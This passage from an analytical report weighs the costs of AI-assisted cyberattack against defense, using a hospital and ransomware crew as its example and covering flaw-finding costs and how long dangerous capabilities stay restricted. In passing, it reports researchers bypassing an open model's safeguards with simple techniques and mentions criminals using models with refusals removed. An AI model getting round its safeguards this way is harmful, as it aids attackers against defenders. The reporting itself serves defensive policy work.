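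If Stuxnet cost $300 million and the defense cost $30 million, the ratio is 10. Slayton calls Stuxnet relatively ineffective and estimates that it delayed Iran's program by less than three months. But if delay was worth $10 billion a year to the attackers, even one month would have been worth about $830 million, nearly three times what they spent.

Criminals, by contrast, may not attack even when the ratio favors them. A crew that must spend $45,000 to get past $300,000 of security has a ratio of 0.15, but it will look for another victim if it expects a ransom of only $30,000. A ratio above 1 may therefore be enough to discourage people who attack for profit, but it offers much less protection against a government or terrorist group that doesn't expect to make money.

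### When both sides spend more

The balance between attack and defense may change even if both sides double their efforts. *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?* (Garfinkel and Dafoe, 2019) explains this with a model of the search for zero-days, which are software flaws unknown to the developer and users. In the model, more searching by both sides helps the attacker when both search only a little, but helps the defender when both already search a great deal.

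Suppose the hospital's software has ten flaws and each side finds any given flaw with probability p, independently of the other. A flaw gives the attacker a way in if the attacker finds it and the defender does not, which has probability p(1 − p). The chance that at least one of the ten gives a way in is then:

1 − (1 − p(1 − p))^10

| Chance that each side finds a given flaw (p) | Expected number of flaws that only the attacker knows | Chance of at least one |
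|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.9 | 61% |
| 0.5 | 2.5 | 94% |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 61% |
| 0.99 | 0.1 | 9% |

While both sides know about few flaws, they mostly know about different ones, so the attacker gains from searching more. Once the defender has found nearly all of the flaws, it has already fixed almost every one the attacker finds. If both sides start by finding one flaw in ten and improve at the same rate, the hospital becomes safer than it was at the start only after both find more than nine in ten.

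Garfinkel and Dafoe calculate the expected number of zero-days, not the chance of having at least one. If the attacker expects to find A of N flaws and the defender expects to find D, the attacker's expected number of zero-days is A × (N − D)/N. With ten flaws and A = D = 10p, that equals 10p(1 − p), the middle column of the table. The example therefore agrees with their model, and both columns peak when each side finds half of the flaws.

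They find the same pattern in ground invasions, where a wall along a whole border is much more than twice as useful as a wall along half of it. But the pattern does not hold everywhere. If each interceptor has a 50% chance of destroying its target, about five of ten missiles get through against ten interceptors, and about 50 of 100 get through against 100. As long as there are too few interceptors to cover the sky, growth on both sides keeps helping the attacker.

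Garfinkel and Dafoe treat a better search tool as equivalent to more investment by both sides, so AI could raise p even if neither side's budget grows. Other things being equal, they expect automation to help attackers in the short run and defenders in the long run. If they are right, a ratio that favors attackers today does not refute Diffusion advocates whose claim is about the long run, but a hospital would still have to defend itself during the years when attackers have the advantage.

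The model's eventual shift toward defense depends on patching. The model assumes that a defender who finds a flaw repairs it everywhere before anyone can exploit it. If the defender repairs in time only a share r of the flaws it finds, the attacker's chance of being able to exploit any given flaw is p(1 − rp). At p = 0.99, a defender who repairs 90% of the flaws it finds has a 68% chance of leaving a way in, compared with 9% for a defender who repairs them all. If r is one half or less, the attacker's chance keeps rising until p = 1, so the model never reaches the phase that favors defense. A hospital with old machines that it cannot take offline may well be in that position.

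The model also assumes that developers introduce no new flaws and that the two sides find flaws independently. New flaws would help the attacker, because the defender might never catch up. Overlapping discoveries would help the defender and could be common if both sides search with the same AI models.

Majumdar and Chavan (2026), in *Defensive Sufficiency in a Stackelberg Model of AI Security*, study similar conditions for attacks on AI systems themselves, such as malicious prompts. They prove that defenders will eventually block every attack on a fixed, finite list if testers always have some minimum chance of finding each remaining attack, repairs work, and later updates do not undo them. With ten attacks and at least a 10% chance of finding each one in every round, 70 rounds are enough to be 99% sure of blocking them all. If the list keeps growing, there can always be some attack that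 defenders have not yet blocked, even if they eventually block each one.

### The whole bill and the next dollar

A total ratio compares everything the two sides have spent, but someone deciding whether to spend more, or whether to release a better model, needs to know what the next step will do. Bono (2026), in *The Adversarial Discount*, offers a marginal ratio for this purpose. If q is the probability of a breach, and a and d are the amounts of AI that the attacker and the defender deploy:

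R = (rise in q from slightly more a) ÷ (fall in q from slightly more d)

A value below 1 favors defense, which is the opposite of the convention for the cost ratio.

Before either side deploys AI, R = α/(δ₀s), where α is the strength that AI initially adds to the attack, δ₀ is the effectiveness of the defender's AI, and s is the breadth of the warning signals it can use. If α = 1 and δ₀s = 2, R is 0.5, which favors defense. But R rises as the defender invests, partly because the attacker can use AI to evade or overwhelm the new defenses. Bono calls this loss of effectiveness the adversarial discount. If the attacker's AI would initially erode the defense at a rate of 50% per unit, R climbs from 0.5 to 2 once the defender has deployed one unit. The hospital is safer than before, but the next unit of AI would help the attacker more than it would help the hospital.

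R also depends on how many systems the hospital must protect and whether a warning on one helps it to detect attacks on the others. For N systems:

R = αN^ρ / (δ₀s(1 + γ(N − 1)))

The symbol γ runs from 0, if the systems share no warnings, to 1, if they share them fully, while ρ measures how thinly extra systems spread the defender's ability to process warnings. If a fixed team must divide its attention equally, ρ equals 1. With ten such systems and the same α and δ₀s, R is 5 without sharing and 0.5 with full sharing. Buying more AI would not have the same effect as connecting the systems.

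The same kind of ratio for Garfinkel and Dafoe's ten flaws sometimes contradicts the total ratio. In each row below, the attacker puts in just enough effort to expect one zero-day, where one unit of effort finds one flaw on average.

| Defender's effort | Attacker's effort | Total ratio (above 1 favors defense) | Marginal ratio (below 1 favors defense) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.1 | 1.1: defense, slightly | 8.1: offense |
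| 5 | 2 | 0.4: offense | 2.5: offense |
| 8 | 5 | 0.63: offense | 0.4: defense |

When the defender has spent eight units, the attacker needs only five, so the total ratio favors attack. But one more unit of attack would add 0.2 expected zero-days, while one more unit of defense would remove 0.5. Someone who saw only the total ratio might give up on defense just as it was becoming effective. When the defender has spent one unit, the total ratio slightly favors defense, but another unit of attack would add 0.9 expected zero-days, while another unit of defense would remove only 0.11.

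The marginal ratio is closer to what the two camps disagree about, because releasing a model adds to the AI that both sides deploy, though perhaps not equally. If a release adds twice as much to the attackers' deployed AI as to the defenders', R has to be below 0.5 for breaches to become less likely.

Bono's a and d also measure how intensively each side deploys AI, not how many dollars it spends. If each unit has a fixed price, multiplying R by the defender's price and dividing by the attacker's gives a ratio per dollar. If a unit of defense costs three times as much as a unit of attack, an R of 0.5 becomes 1.5, which favors offense. Bono's paper is purely theoretical and measures none of these quantities, so a hospital can't learn from it whether its own ratio is above or below 1.

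### What a published ratio must disclose

Readers should be able to recompute a cost ratio under choices other than the publisher's own. For that they need:

- the attacker's goal, the chance of success it requires, and whether the attack must stay secret
- both bills, line by line and for the same period, with each entry marked as a recorded payment, an estimate, or a figure borrowed from another country or company
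- the cost of failed attempts, or a statement that it is missing
- whether the sums are what each side spent or the least it would have needed, and whether the attack succeeded
- the rule for sharing a defense among several threats and a tool among several targets
- whether the ratio is total or marginal, which side's cost is on top, and how much the defender was already spending
- the share of known flaws that the defender had repaired in time
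- the value of the goal to each side, kept separate from the costs
- a range instead of a single number, and the smallest change to any one entry that would reverse the verdict

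## What AI-run attacks and defenses cost today

Most published cost figures for AI hacking give only the price of running a model for one step, such as finding a flaw or writing a fix. AI companies charge by the token, a piece of text usually shorter than a word, so the price covers everything the model reads and writes, including its failed attempts, but not the labor of the people who check the results.

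### Finding a flaw and exploiting it

The best-known figure comes from Anthropic's search for flaws in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026, *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities*). A thousand runs of a model that Anthropic had offered only to selected organizations cost under $20,000 in total and produced several dozen findings, including a 27-year-old flaw that lets an outsider crash the machine. The run that found that flaw cost less than $50, but nobody could have known beforehand which run would succeed. Several hundred runs on FFmpeg, a program that processes video, cost about $10,000.

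In *Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics?*, Pesoli, Errico and Cavallaro (2026) take "several dozen" to mean 24 to 48, which means the OpenBSD search cost at most $417 to $833 per finding. But a finding may not be worth an attacker's or a developer's time. Anthropic sent Mozilla 112 reports about its Firefox browser, produced with an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6. All 112 described real bugs, according to Carlini and colleagues, but Pesoli and colleagues count only 22 as accepted vulnerabilities. If the same share held for OpenBSD, the upper limit would rise to between $2,100 and $4,200 per vulnerability. The share for OpenBSD may well be higher, because Anthropic had the newer model filter out trivial bugs.

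Experts also have to check the reports, which Pesoli and colleagues assume takes half an hour to two hours per report, at $100 to $250 an hour. At those rates, checking the 112 Firefox reports would cost $5,600 to $56,000, or $255 to $2,545 per accepted vulnerability. These figures are illustrative, not Mozilla's actual costs, but they suggest that checking reports can cost as much as searching for vulnerabilities.

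An exploit is a program that uses a flaw to do something the attacker wants. Anthropic spent about $4,000 on several hundred attempts to have Opus 4.6 write exploits for Firefox. Two worked, at about $2,000 each, but they were crude and worked only in a test version without some of the browser's protections. Liverton Security's *What Claude Mythos Actually Costs to Run* repeats an Anthropic figure of under $2,000 for each exploit that gives an ordinary user of a Linux machine full control of it.

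Neither figure is the price of a break-in. In 2024, the exploit broker Crowdfense reportedly offered up to $3 million for a way into the Chrome browser, because its customers want an exclusive, reliable exploit that works against every protection. An attacker who has an exploit still has to choose a victim, get in, avoid notice and collect the money. Lohn (2025), in *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance*, notes that published estimates of what an attack costs differ by a factor of a million.

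### Writing a fix

DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, ran the AI Cyber Challenge from 2023 to 2025. In the final, seven teams' systems worked without human help to find and patch flaws that the organizers had planted in real open-source software. DARPA put the average cost at about $152 per competition task and compared it with rewards for human bug hunters, which range from hundreds to hundreds of thousands of dollars.

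DARPA's *AIxCC Main Stage Presentation* gives $152 as the average cost of a scored success in its AI contest, which could be a patch, a demonstration that a flaw exists, a correct verdict on a warning from another tool, or a bundle of these. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Pentagon Contest Develops AI Tools to Find and Patch Dangerous IT Flaws* misreports this as the average cost to find and patch a vulnerability. The slides also list total spending of $359,000, including $82,000 for language models, and 43 planted flaws patched. That works out to about $8,300 per patched flaw, 55 times the $152 figure. This is too high for a single repair, since several teams often paid to fix the same flaw and the money also uncovered 18 real flaws. The cost of one repair probably lies between the two figures.

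In *SoK*, Zhang, Park and colleagues (2026) gave two simpler AI agents the planted flaws, along with inputs that triggered them, and asked for patches. Running the models cost $341. Checking the patches by hand took two person-weeks, which would cost $8,000 to $20,000 at Pesoli and colleagues' hourly rates, at least 23 times as much.

Reviewers needed to check even the patches that passed every automatic test, and they rejected 38% of those from one agent and 46% of those from the other. Some patches stopped an endless loop after a fixed number of rounds without removing its cause, and one prevented a crash but gave pictures the wrong colors at the edges. The contest's winning system did better, with about 84% of its patches correct, but a hospital would still need to catch the incorrect ones before installing them.

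### One ratio, recomputed

To compare attack with defense, both sides should work on the same software. Zhang, Ji and colleagues (2025), in *BountyBench*, tested eight AI agents on the same 40 flaws that Murray and colleagues used to represent AI ability. Each agent had up to three attempts to find a flaw without any hint, to exploit one that a report described, and to patch it. Dividing an agent's model bill by its successes gives a cost for each step. (The published bills must be totals for all 40 flaws, because they are too large for a single task under the test's limits on length.)

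| Agent | Per flaw found | Per exploit | Per patch | Exploit ÷ patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Codex CLI with o4-mini | $35 | $1.15 | $0.58 | 2.0 |
| OpenAI Codex CLI with o3-high | $25 | $1.79 | $1.25 | 1.4 |
| Custom agent with Claude 3.7 | $102 | $2.33 | $2.75 | 0.85 |
| Claude Code | $93 | $1.74 | $2.34 | 0.74 |
| Custom agent with GPT-4.1 | None found | $0.23 | $1.45 | 0.16 |

The last column gives the ratio of the attacker's cost to the defender's for a narrow goal, exploiting a flaw that both sides already know. The ratio favors defense for the two Codex agents and offense for the other six, three of which the table omits. The Codex agents are built for writing software, which may explain why they patch well. They also refused to continue, on safety grounds, in 11% to 14% of cases, while the others rarely or never did. Those refusals may have made their exploits look more expensive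 than they would be for criminals using a model with its refusals removed.

Finding a flaw costs far more than exploiting or patching it. If neither side knows about the flaw, both have to pay for the search, and the ratio of the attacker's cost to the defender's moves toward 1. With o3-high, the attacker would pay $24.60 for the search and nothing more for the exploit, because the search task already requires a working one. The defender would pay the same $24.60 plus $1.25 for the patch, so the ratio would be 0.95.

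These figures all leave out the work that follows a patch. Suppose the 300-bed hospital runs one of the flawed programs on 200 machines, uses o3-high to patch it, and pays its staff $100 an hour. In the test by Zhang, Park and colleagues, reviewers spent about an hour and a quarter per correct patch, so review would add $125. The remaining amounts are invented: $1,000 for ten hours of testing on spare machines, $500 for five managers to spend an hour approving the change, $5,000 for 15 minutes of installation per machine, and $3,000 for work lost while the machines are down. The total is about $9,600.

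| What the ratio counts | Attack | Defense | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model use only | $1.79 | $1.25 | 1.4 |
| The hospital's other costs as well | $1.79 | $9,626 | 0.0002 |
| The crew's other costs too | $5,002 | $9,626 | 0.52 |
| The patch goes out with 19 others, and the crew needs this flaw | $5,002 | $601 | 8.3 |
| The patch goes out with 19 others, and any of the 20 flaws will do | $5,002 | $12,025 | 0.42 |

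A fair comparison includes costs beyond the model for both the ransomware crew and the hospital. When the $5,000 that the crew spent on each hospital in the earlier example is included, the attack costs about half as much as the defense. Adding only the hospital's costs makes attack look more than 5,000 times cheaper than defense.

The result then depends on how the hospital divides its costs among patches. If it installs 20 patches in one monthly update, each accounts for only a twentieth of the testing, approval, installation and downtime, and the ratio rises to 8.3. But a ransomware crew can use any of the 20 flaws to shut down the hospital, so the hospital needs all 20 patches to stop the attack. The last row is therefore the fairest of the five for this kind of attack. It favors offense by a little more than two to one, a much smaller advantage than in the second row, and it could favor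 defense with different guesses about staff time.

### Why defenders cannot automate as freely

Dave Chismon, chief technology officer for architecture at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), thinks the staff costs will be hard to remove. *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reports the argument he made that September. An attacker's AI can try repeatedly without supervision because it gets a clear signal of success. An exploit either works or fails, and malware either "calls home" or doesn't. Defensive work often has no such signal. A month without a break-in could mean that a new firewall rule worked or that nobody tried to get in.

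Mistakes also do more harm to defenders. An attacker who fails usually loses only one attempt, but a bad patch or firewall rule can take down the systems it was supposed to protect. Chismon wrote that some board members would see little difference between that and a real attack. So a person has to weigh each action and answer for it. The hospital would still pay $1,500 for testing and approval even if the model were free.

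The rejected patches from DARPA's contest support Chismon's argument, since they passed every automatic test and were still wrong. But the argument is stronger for people who run networks than for people who write software. Developers can search a copy of the code without endangering a live system. For flaws that corrupt memory, a standard tool reports whether the error is real. Carlini and colleagues had met no false alarms from it in FFmpeg. Attackers do not always get a clear signal either. If their malware goes silent, it may have crashed, or the hospital may have found it and be watching.

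Defenders also have advantages. Lohn collects nine arguments for each side and concludes that AI will not uniformly favor either one. Defenders decide how their networks are built and can watch what happens inside them, while an intruder has to explore an unfamiliar network without being noticed. The hospital can give its AI a list of its machines and a record of normal traffic, which the crew must work to get.

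A developer can also remove a flaw for every user. Mozilla reported that Mythos Preview had identified 271 bugs for a single release of Firefox. Attackers can no longer use the ones Mozilla fixed against people who install that release. Suppose the hospital's program ran on its supplier's computers instead, and the supplier served 1,000 hospitals. The supplier would pay $1,626 once for the patch, review, testing and approval, or less than $2 per hospital. If the hospitals ran the program on their own machines, installation and downtime would still cost each of them $8,000, however good the supplier's patch was.

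Like Garfinkel and Dafoe, Carlini and colleagues expect defenders to gain more in the long run, when developers can use such models to fix bugs before releasing new code, though attackers could have the advantage at first. In April 2026, developers had fully patched fewer than 1% of the potential vulnerabilities that Anthropic had found. The newsletter Resilient Cyber reports that about 50 partner organizations then used the model to find more than 10,000 serious flaws in roughly a month. Cheap discovery leaves developers with a lot of repair work, which many open-source developers would have to do unpaid on evenings and weekends.

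Chismon thinks defenders should start using AI now. The NCSC recommends starting with low-risk uses, such as summarizing reports about new threats, and judging each automated action by its reach, impact, criticality, predictability and reversibility. A hospital might let AI quarantine one office laptop without approval, but require approval before it acts on systems in the intensive care unit. Staff would then have fewer actions to approve, without putting patients at risk.

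### Defenders with little money

*Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (Murphy and Stone, 2025) argues that the debate about attack and defense has mostly been about companies such as Google, which can afford to adopt new defenses quickly. It calls the rest "trailing-edge organizations", which run old software, employ too few security staff and install patches late. In a UK government survey it cites, only 32% of businesses had a policy of applying security updates within two weeks, 40% used two-factor authentication, and 19% had given staff any security training in the past year.

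Underspending on defense may have been a sensible bet, because skilled attackers were few and had richer victims to choose from, so most poorly defended companies escaped. *Offense at Scale*, by the security company Irregular, makes the same point about "attacker scarcity". Irregular argues that AI can end this scarcity without running whole attacks, just by speeding up the steps that used to need an expert. The article gives no dollar figures, so it can't be used to calculate the attacker's side of a cost ratio. But if AI cut a crew's cost per victim from $5,000 to $500, a clinic that would pay a ransom of only $3,000 would become worth attacking, even if its defenses were no worse than before.

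The cost of running the best models could widen the gap between attackers and defenders. *Tipping the Scales* (2025), a report from the Washington think tank CNAS, points out that the most capable AI needs far more computing power than older security tools did. Defenders may be unable to afford it for everything they must protect, while an attacker can spend the same money on one weak spot. A hospital that searched 100 programs for flaws, each as thoroughly as Anthropic searched OpenBSD, could pay up to $2 million, while an attacker could search one for $20,000. Suppliers can spread the cost of searching common programs across all their customers, but a hospital with custom software must pay the full cost of searching it.

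Both restricted access and money limit who can use these systems. *Mythos and Cybersecurity* (Schneier on Security, 2026) describes how Anthropic limited Mythos Preview to roughly 50 organizations in April 2026, including Microsoft, Apple and Amazon Web Services. The finalists in DARPA's contest released their systems for anyone to use, but those systems ran on large rented clusters with budgets of hundreds of dollars per challenge. Zhang, Park and colleagues note that small teams need a cheap system that runs on one machine.

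Cheaper AI alone would probably not protect the weakest defenders. In 2017, the credit agency Equifax received a warning about a serious software flaw and began patching at once, but it missed one old application. Attackers used that application to take the records of about 148 million Americans. Equifax had a security staff and could have afforded better security, but it relied on employees to know which software ran where and had not followed an audit's advice to keep an accurate inventory and automate its patching. A model that wrote patches for free would not have found the forgotten application, though one with access to the whole network might have.

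Murphy and Stone wrote before Mythos Preview, and much of their argument is a forecast. The survey shows that many organizations neglect basic precautions, but not how much more often AI will lead criminals to attack them. The gap between well-funded and poorly funded defenders is still wide enough that a publisher should report a separate ratio for each. The ratio for poorly funded defenders should reflect what they actually do as well as what they could buy.

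### Who could publish these costs

Pesoli and colleagues list what anyone who reports an AI search for flaws should disclose, including the number of runs, the cost of failed runs, how many reports the developer received and accepted, how many hours people spent checking and reviewing, and whether a patch followed. None of this requires publishing details that would help an attacker.

AI companies could publish the model costs every quarter, since they already have the bills. But they sell the models and choose which searches to describe, so an independent tester such as AISI should also repeat a fixed set of attack and defense tasks. Mozilla and other large developers could report the hours that review and release take. The hospital's own figures are the hardest to obtain. The NCSC plans to use AI agents to find and fix weaknesses across government networks and critical infrastructure, under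 a program called Cyber Shield. It could record approvals, downtime and installation time during that work. An annual figure from a few dozen organizations would be enough to replace the guesses in the hospital example.

Model costs go out of date quickly. Opus 4.6 cost up to $25 per million output tokens, and Forescout, a security company, found that open models such as DeepSeek 3.2 could handle basic tasks for a fraction of that. If testers publish token counts as well as dollar costs, readers can recalculate the costs at current prices.

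Testers cannot correct for better models in the same way. When Anthropic repeated its Firefox experiment with Mythos Preview, the number of working exploits rose from two to 181. Even if the second experiment had cost ten times as much as the first, the cost per exploit would have fallen from $2,000 to about $220. They therefore have to rerun the tasks with each important new model. The BountyBench agents used models from early 2025, so their costs are now useful mainly as a baseline.

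Staff costs fall much more slowly, so the ratio can change even when both sides use the same AI. If agents took over most of the crew's work and cut its cost per hospital from $5,000 to $500, while the hospital still spent $9,600 on its patch, the ratio would fall from 0.52 to 0.05. To return the ratio to 0.52, the hospital would have to cut its own cost to about $960 by automating much of the testing, approval and installation that Chismon says still needs people.

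## Timing how long a dangerous capability stays restricted

Cost ratios describe contests in which both sides have AI. But the first company to develop a dangerous capability can let defenders use it while withholding it from attackers. Toner wants defenders to use the adaptation buffer, which includes this period and any earlier time when people can already see the capability coming.

A dangerous capability first appears in an expensive, restricted model and stays restricted until it becomes cheap enough to reproduce that some developer publishes a model anyone can download. During this buffer, defenders can use the restricted model to look for their own weaknesses. They can also do much of their preparation without AI, such as teaching power grid operators what to expect and planning how to recover from a large attack.

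Toner suggests two ways to lengthen the buffer. Keeping the most capable models private for longer delays its end, and getting better at forecasting dangerous capabilities makes it start earlier. Suppose a hacking ability appears in a restricted model in January and in a public one in June, which gives defenders five months to prepare. If tests had given clear warning the previous July, they would have had 11 months, with no extra restriction.

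Both methods could fail if progress is very fast. Toner worries that the buffer might be too short, or that operators of critical infrastructure might find it too hard to change their security practices. Someone might also discover a technique that suddenly makes models that are already publicly available much better at hacking, which would leave defenders with no buffer.

### Choosing what to time

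Anyone who wants to measure a buffer needs a fixed task and three dates:

1. Choose a task that represents the danger, and set the pass mark and the testing conditions.
2. Date the first restricted model that passes.
3. Date the first open-weight model that passes under the same conditions.
4. Date the first model that passes on ordinary hardware, such as a gaming computer.

A forecast could replace the first of those dates, but forecasts rarely become clear on a particular day.

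The pass mark can matter a great deal, as it does in The Last Ones, AISI's simulated attack on a corporate network. The exercise has 32 steps, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to finish it. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that Mythos Preview was the first model to finish, in three of ten runs. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for Opus 4.6. AISI and its US counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), later gave the same exercise to Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average and finished one run in ten. Moonshot planned to publish the weights by July 27, 2026, and the table assumes that it did.

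| Pass mark | Closed model | Open-weight model | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Step 11 on average | Opus 4.5, November 2025 | GLM-5.2, June 2026 | Just under 7 months |
| Step 16 on average | Opus 4.6, February 2026 | Kimi K3, July 2026 | 5 to 6 months |
| One finished run in ten | Mythos Preview, April 2026 | Kimi K3, July 2026 | Under 4 months |
| Three finished runs in ten | Mythos Preview, April 2026 | None by July 2026 | More than 3 months |

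With only ten runs, luck also affects the result. A model that finishes one run in 20 on average has a 40% chance of finishing at least one of ten, and a model that finishes one in ten has a 35% chance of finishing none. If the two institutes repeated the exercise, Kimi K3 might well miss the third pass mark.

The measured lag also depends on the hacking task. Cornelißen (2026), in *GLM-5.3*, lists the results Z.ai published for GLM-5.3, the successor to GLM-5.2. GLM-5.3 scored 84.5% on CyberGym, which tests whether a model can find known flaws. That was slightly ahead of the closed models Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, so by that measure the lag had disappeared. But GLM-5.3 was still well behind both at exploiting flaws, which is closer to what a ransomware crew needs.

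The time and tools that testers allow can change the result. On ExploitGym, a test of exploit writing, GLM-5.3 scored 105 with a two-hour limit and 130 with a six-hour limit, so it would pass a mark of 120 only with the longer limit. AISI says in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* that it probably underestimated open-weight models slightly, because it did not adapt its setup to get the best out of them. This would make the measured lag too long.

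Testers also need to keep using a test after the best models have solved it, to find out when an open-weight model does. Kovacs (2026), in *UK's Hardest AI Hacking Test Doesn't Survive Its First Round*, reports that GPT-6 and GPT-6.2 Astra have beaten the hardest network exercise AISI has built, so timing can begin for a harder task. AISI would also have to run older closed models on the exercise, because if one of them can beat it, the timing should start earlier.

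### Current estimates of the open-weight lag

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, publishes an index of general ability. *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months* (Edwards and Emberson, 2026) found that the lag on this index has averaged four months since January 2026, up from the three months Epoch reported the previous October.

Hacking tests are a better guide to hacking risk than the general index, and they showed the lag shrinking. AISI put it at four to seven months in mid-2026, compared with six to ten months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025. Defenders were therefore probably losing time, although the general index suggested they were gaining it.

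Epoch also has an index for hacking. In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, Barry finds that GLM-5.3 scored about as well as the best closed models had six to seven months earlier. Z.ai published GLM-5.3's weights on August 28, 2026, so it would be about as good at hacking as the best closed models of February, which predate Mythos Preview.

In a more urgent warning to defenders, Anthropic researchers Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) wrote in *GLM-5.3 and the Spread of Advanced Cyber Capabilities* that models with capabilities similar to Mythos Preview's "have now arrived". Anthropic competes with GLM-5.3's developer, Z.ai, and has an interest in portraying the model as dangerous, but CAISI also judged it the most capable open-weight model at hacking. The security company Irregular found that GLM-5.3 could complete three of 13 multi-stage attacks at least once,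 a record for an open-weight model but still behind the leading models, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026). *Anthropic Finds GLM-5.3 Nears Mythos Preview in Exploit Tests* (Abdullahi, 2026) describes Anthropic's results as showing that GLM-5.3 came close to Mythos Preview but did not match it.

The two estimates conflict less than they seem to, because Anthropic's is for exploit building, while Barry's index combines several tests. Both would be consistent with a lag of about five months for exploit building and six or seven months for hacking in general.

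### Project Glasswing

Anthropic deliberately created a buffer on April 7, 2026, when it announced Mythos Preview and started Project Glasswing, which gave selected defenders access first. Constellation Research's *Anthropic launches Project Glasswing, Claude Mythos Preview in AI cybersecurity push* (2026) names Google, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation among the initial partners. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced on June 2 that the company would add about 150 organizations to the original 50 or so. A regional hospital would have benefited mainly from repairs to the software it used.

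Anthropic did not say how many of their 10,000 serious flaws the first partners had fixed. Its May 22 update, *Project Glasswing* (2026), gave more detail about Anthropic's own search of over 1,000 open-source projects.

| Stage reached by May 22 | Number of flaws |
|---|---|
| Mythos Preview rated the flaw as serious | 6,202 |
| Security experts had checked it | 1,752 |
| They found that it was real | 1,587 |
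| They agreed that it was serious | 1,094 |
| Anthropic had reported it to the developers as serious | 530 |
| The developers had patched it | 75 |

The 530 include some flaws that Anthropic reported without checking because developers asked it to. After about six weeks, developers had patched 14% of the serious flaws reported to them, or about 2% of the nearly 3,900 that Anthropic expected its findings to contain. Anthropic said that most developers were still early in the usual 90-day repair period and that some might have patched flaws without announcing it. But it also called the low number a sign of a real problem. Some maintainers had asked it to send reports more slowly because they could not keep up.

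Companies repairing their own code moved faster. They used another Anthropic model, Opus 4.7, to patch more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks, though that figure includes less serious ones.

Meanwhile, competitors were catching up. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) relays the skeptics' point that OpenAI's GPT-5.5, also from April, performed about as well as Mythos Preview on a range of hacking tests. Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026) reports that by late June, OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber led Anthropic's newer Mythos 5 on key tests.

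Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on August 14. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that the company held back the weights for two weeks to strengthen the safeguards, while selected security partners used the model. This second, much shorter buffer lasted about as long as developers took on average to patch a serious flaw that Mythos Preview had found. Once the weights were public, Fasano and colleagues bypassed the safeguards with simple techniques in 64% to 100% of their simulated tests.

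Defenders had 143 days between the announcement of Mythos Preview and the release of GLM-5.3's weights. A developer who received a report after May 30 would still have been within the 90-day repair period when the weights were released. As of May 22, Anthropic had yet to report 827 confirmed flaws, and nobody had checked about 4,450 of the findings that Mythos Preview rated as serious. Attackers with GLM-5.3 would not necessarily find the same flaws, but 143 days was probably too short for the ordinary repair process to handle everything Mythos Preview had found.

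### Is the gap at most a few months?

In their Knight First Amendment Institute essay, Kapoor and Narayanan estimate that a capability stays restricted for a few months at most, but they count paid access as public use. By that definition, if GPT-5.5 matched Mythos Preview, the gap in this case was less than a month. But paid access is less useful to criminals than open weights, because OpenAI can monitor its customers and block those who attack people.

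For open weights, a five-month lag fits the estimate, and a seven-month lag fits it only loosely. "At most" is too strong, since AISI measured lags of up to ten months in 2025. The claim is a fair description of hacking ability in 2026, but it does not establish a limit for future models or for biology.

A capability takes longer to reach ordinary hardware than to appear in a model with open weights. Cornelißen reports that GLM-5.3 needs at least 217 GB of memory, about seven times as much as a high-end gaming card has. Toner's estimate of a couple of years before a capability runs on a laptop could therefore also be right. But that delay would do little to protect the hospital, because a crew with $50,000 can rent the computing power. AISI estimated that one full run of its network exercise with GLM-5.2 cost $46. The crew has to wait only until the weights are published, so that is the date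 that matters for this attack.

### Why spread does not show who benefits

Once Z.ai published GLM-5.3's weights, both the crew and the hospital could use them. Fogelson, Brown and colleagues (2026), in *Two AI Metrics Diverged*, ask when a capability will spread in this way. They compare a leading developer that spends exponentially more on computing with a small one whose budget stays fixed. Both benefit from better chips and algorithms, so if P is a model's score and C₀ is the computing power that both start with, the gap between them after t years is:

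P(bᵗC₀) − P(aᵗC₀), where b > a > 1

Here a is the yearly growth from better chips and algorithms, and b also includes growth from the leader's extra spending. They prove that the gap eventually shrinks to zero if the score rises smoothly with computing and has an upper limit. For example, no model can exploit more than 100% of the flaws in a test, so the small developer eventually catches up. If the score has no upper limit, as with the length of the tasks a model can complete, the gap may never close.

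The buffer can grow even as the gap in scores shrinks. For illustration, Fogelson and colleagues assume that the small developer advances at about 55% of the leader's pace. The small developer then takes about 1.8 years to reach a capability that the leader reaches in one year, a lag of ten months. For a capability that the leader reaches after two years, the lag is 20 months. The lag keeps growing even on a test where both developers end up with nearly perfect scores. AISI, however, found that the lag was shrinking, perhaps because open-weight developers do not have fixed budgets.

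Some dangers depend on crossing a fixed threshold, such as reliably reproducing a software flaw, and Fogelson and colleagues expect many developers to cross such thresholds eventually. Other dangers depend on how many targets an attacker can hit, or how quickly, and a developer's lead in these abilities may last. Attackers and defenders may also need different skills. One model may be better at finding flaws and another at writing patches, so we can learn little from the spread of either about whether attackers or defenders gain overall.

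GLM-5.3 could help both defenders and attackers. The hospital's suppliers can use it to search their own code for vulnerabilities. But Lee (2026), in *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap*, used it to turn Firefox fixes that users had not yet received into working exploits for about $1,000 each. Whether the model's release helped attackers more than defenders depends partly on countermeasure time, which the length of the buffer does not measure.

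### Opposite conclusions from the same buffer

Kapoor and Narayanan see the short gap as a reason to put resilience first, so that schools, hospitals and power grids are ready when it closes. Z.ai went further when it released GLM-5.3, arguing that open-source developers and small security teams should have advanced defensive tools too, Baptista and Chen report. Project Glasswing gives this argument some support, since many of the people who had to repair the flaws were volunteers outside the companies with access.

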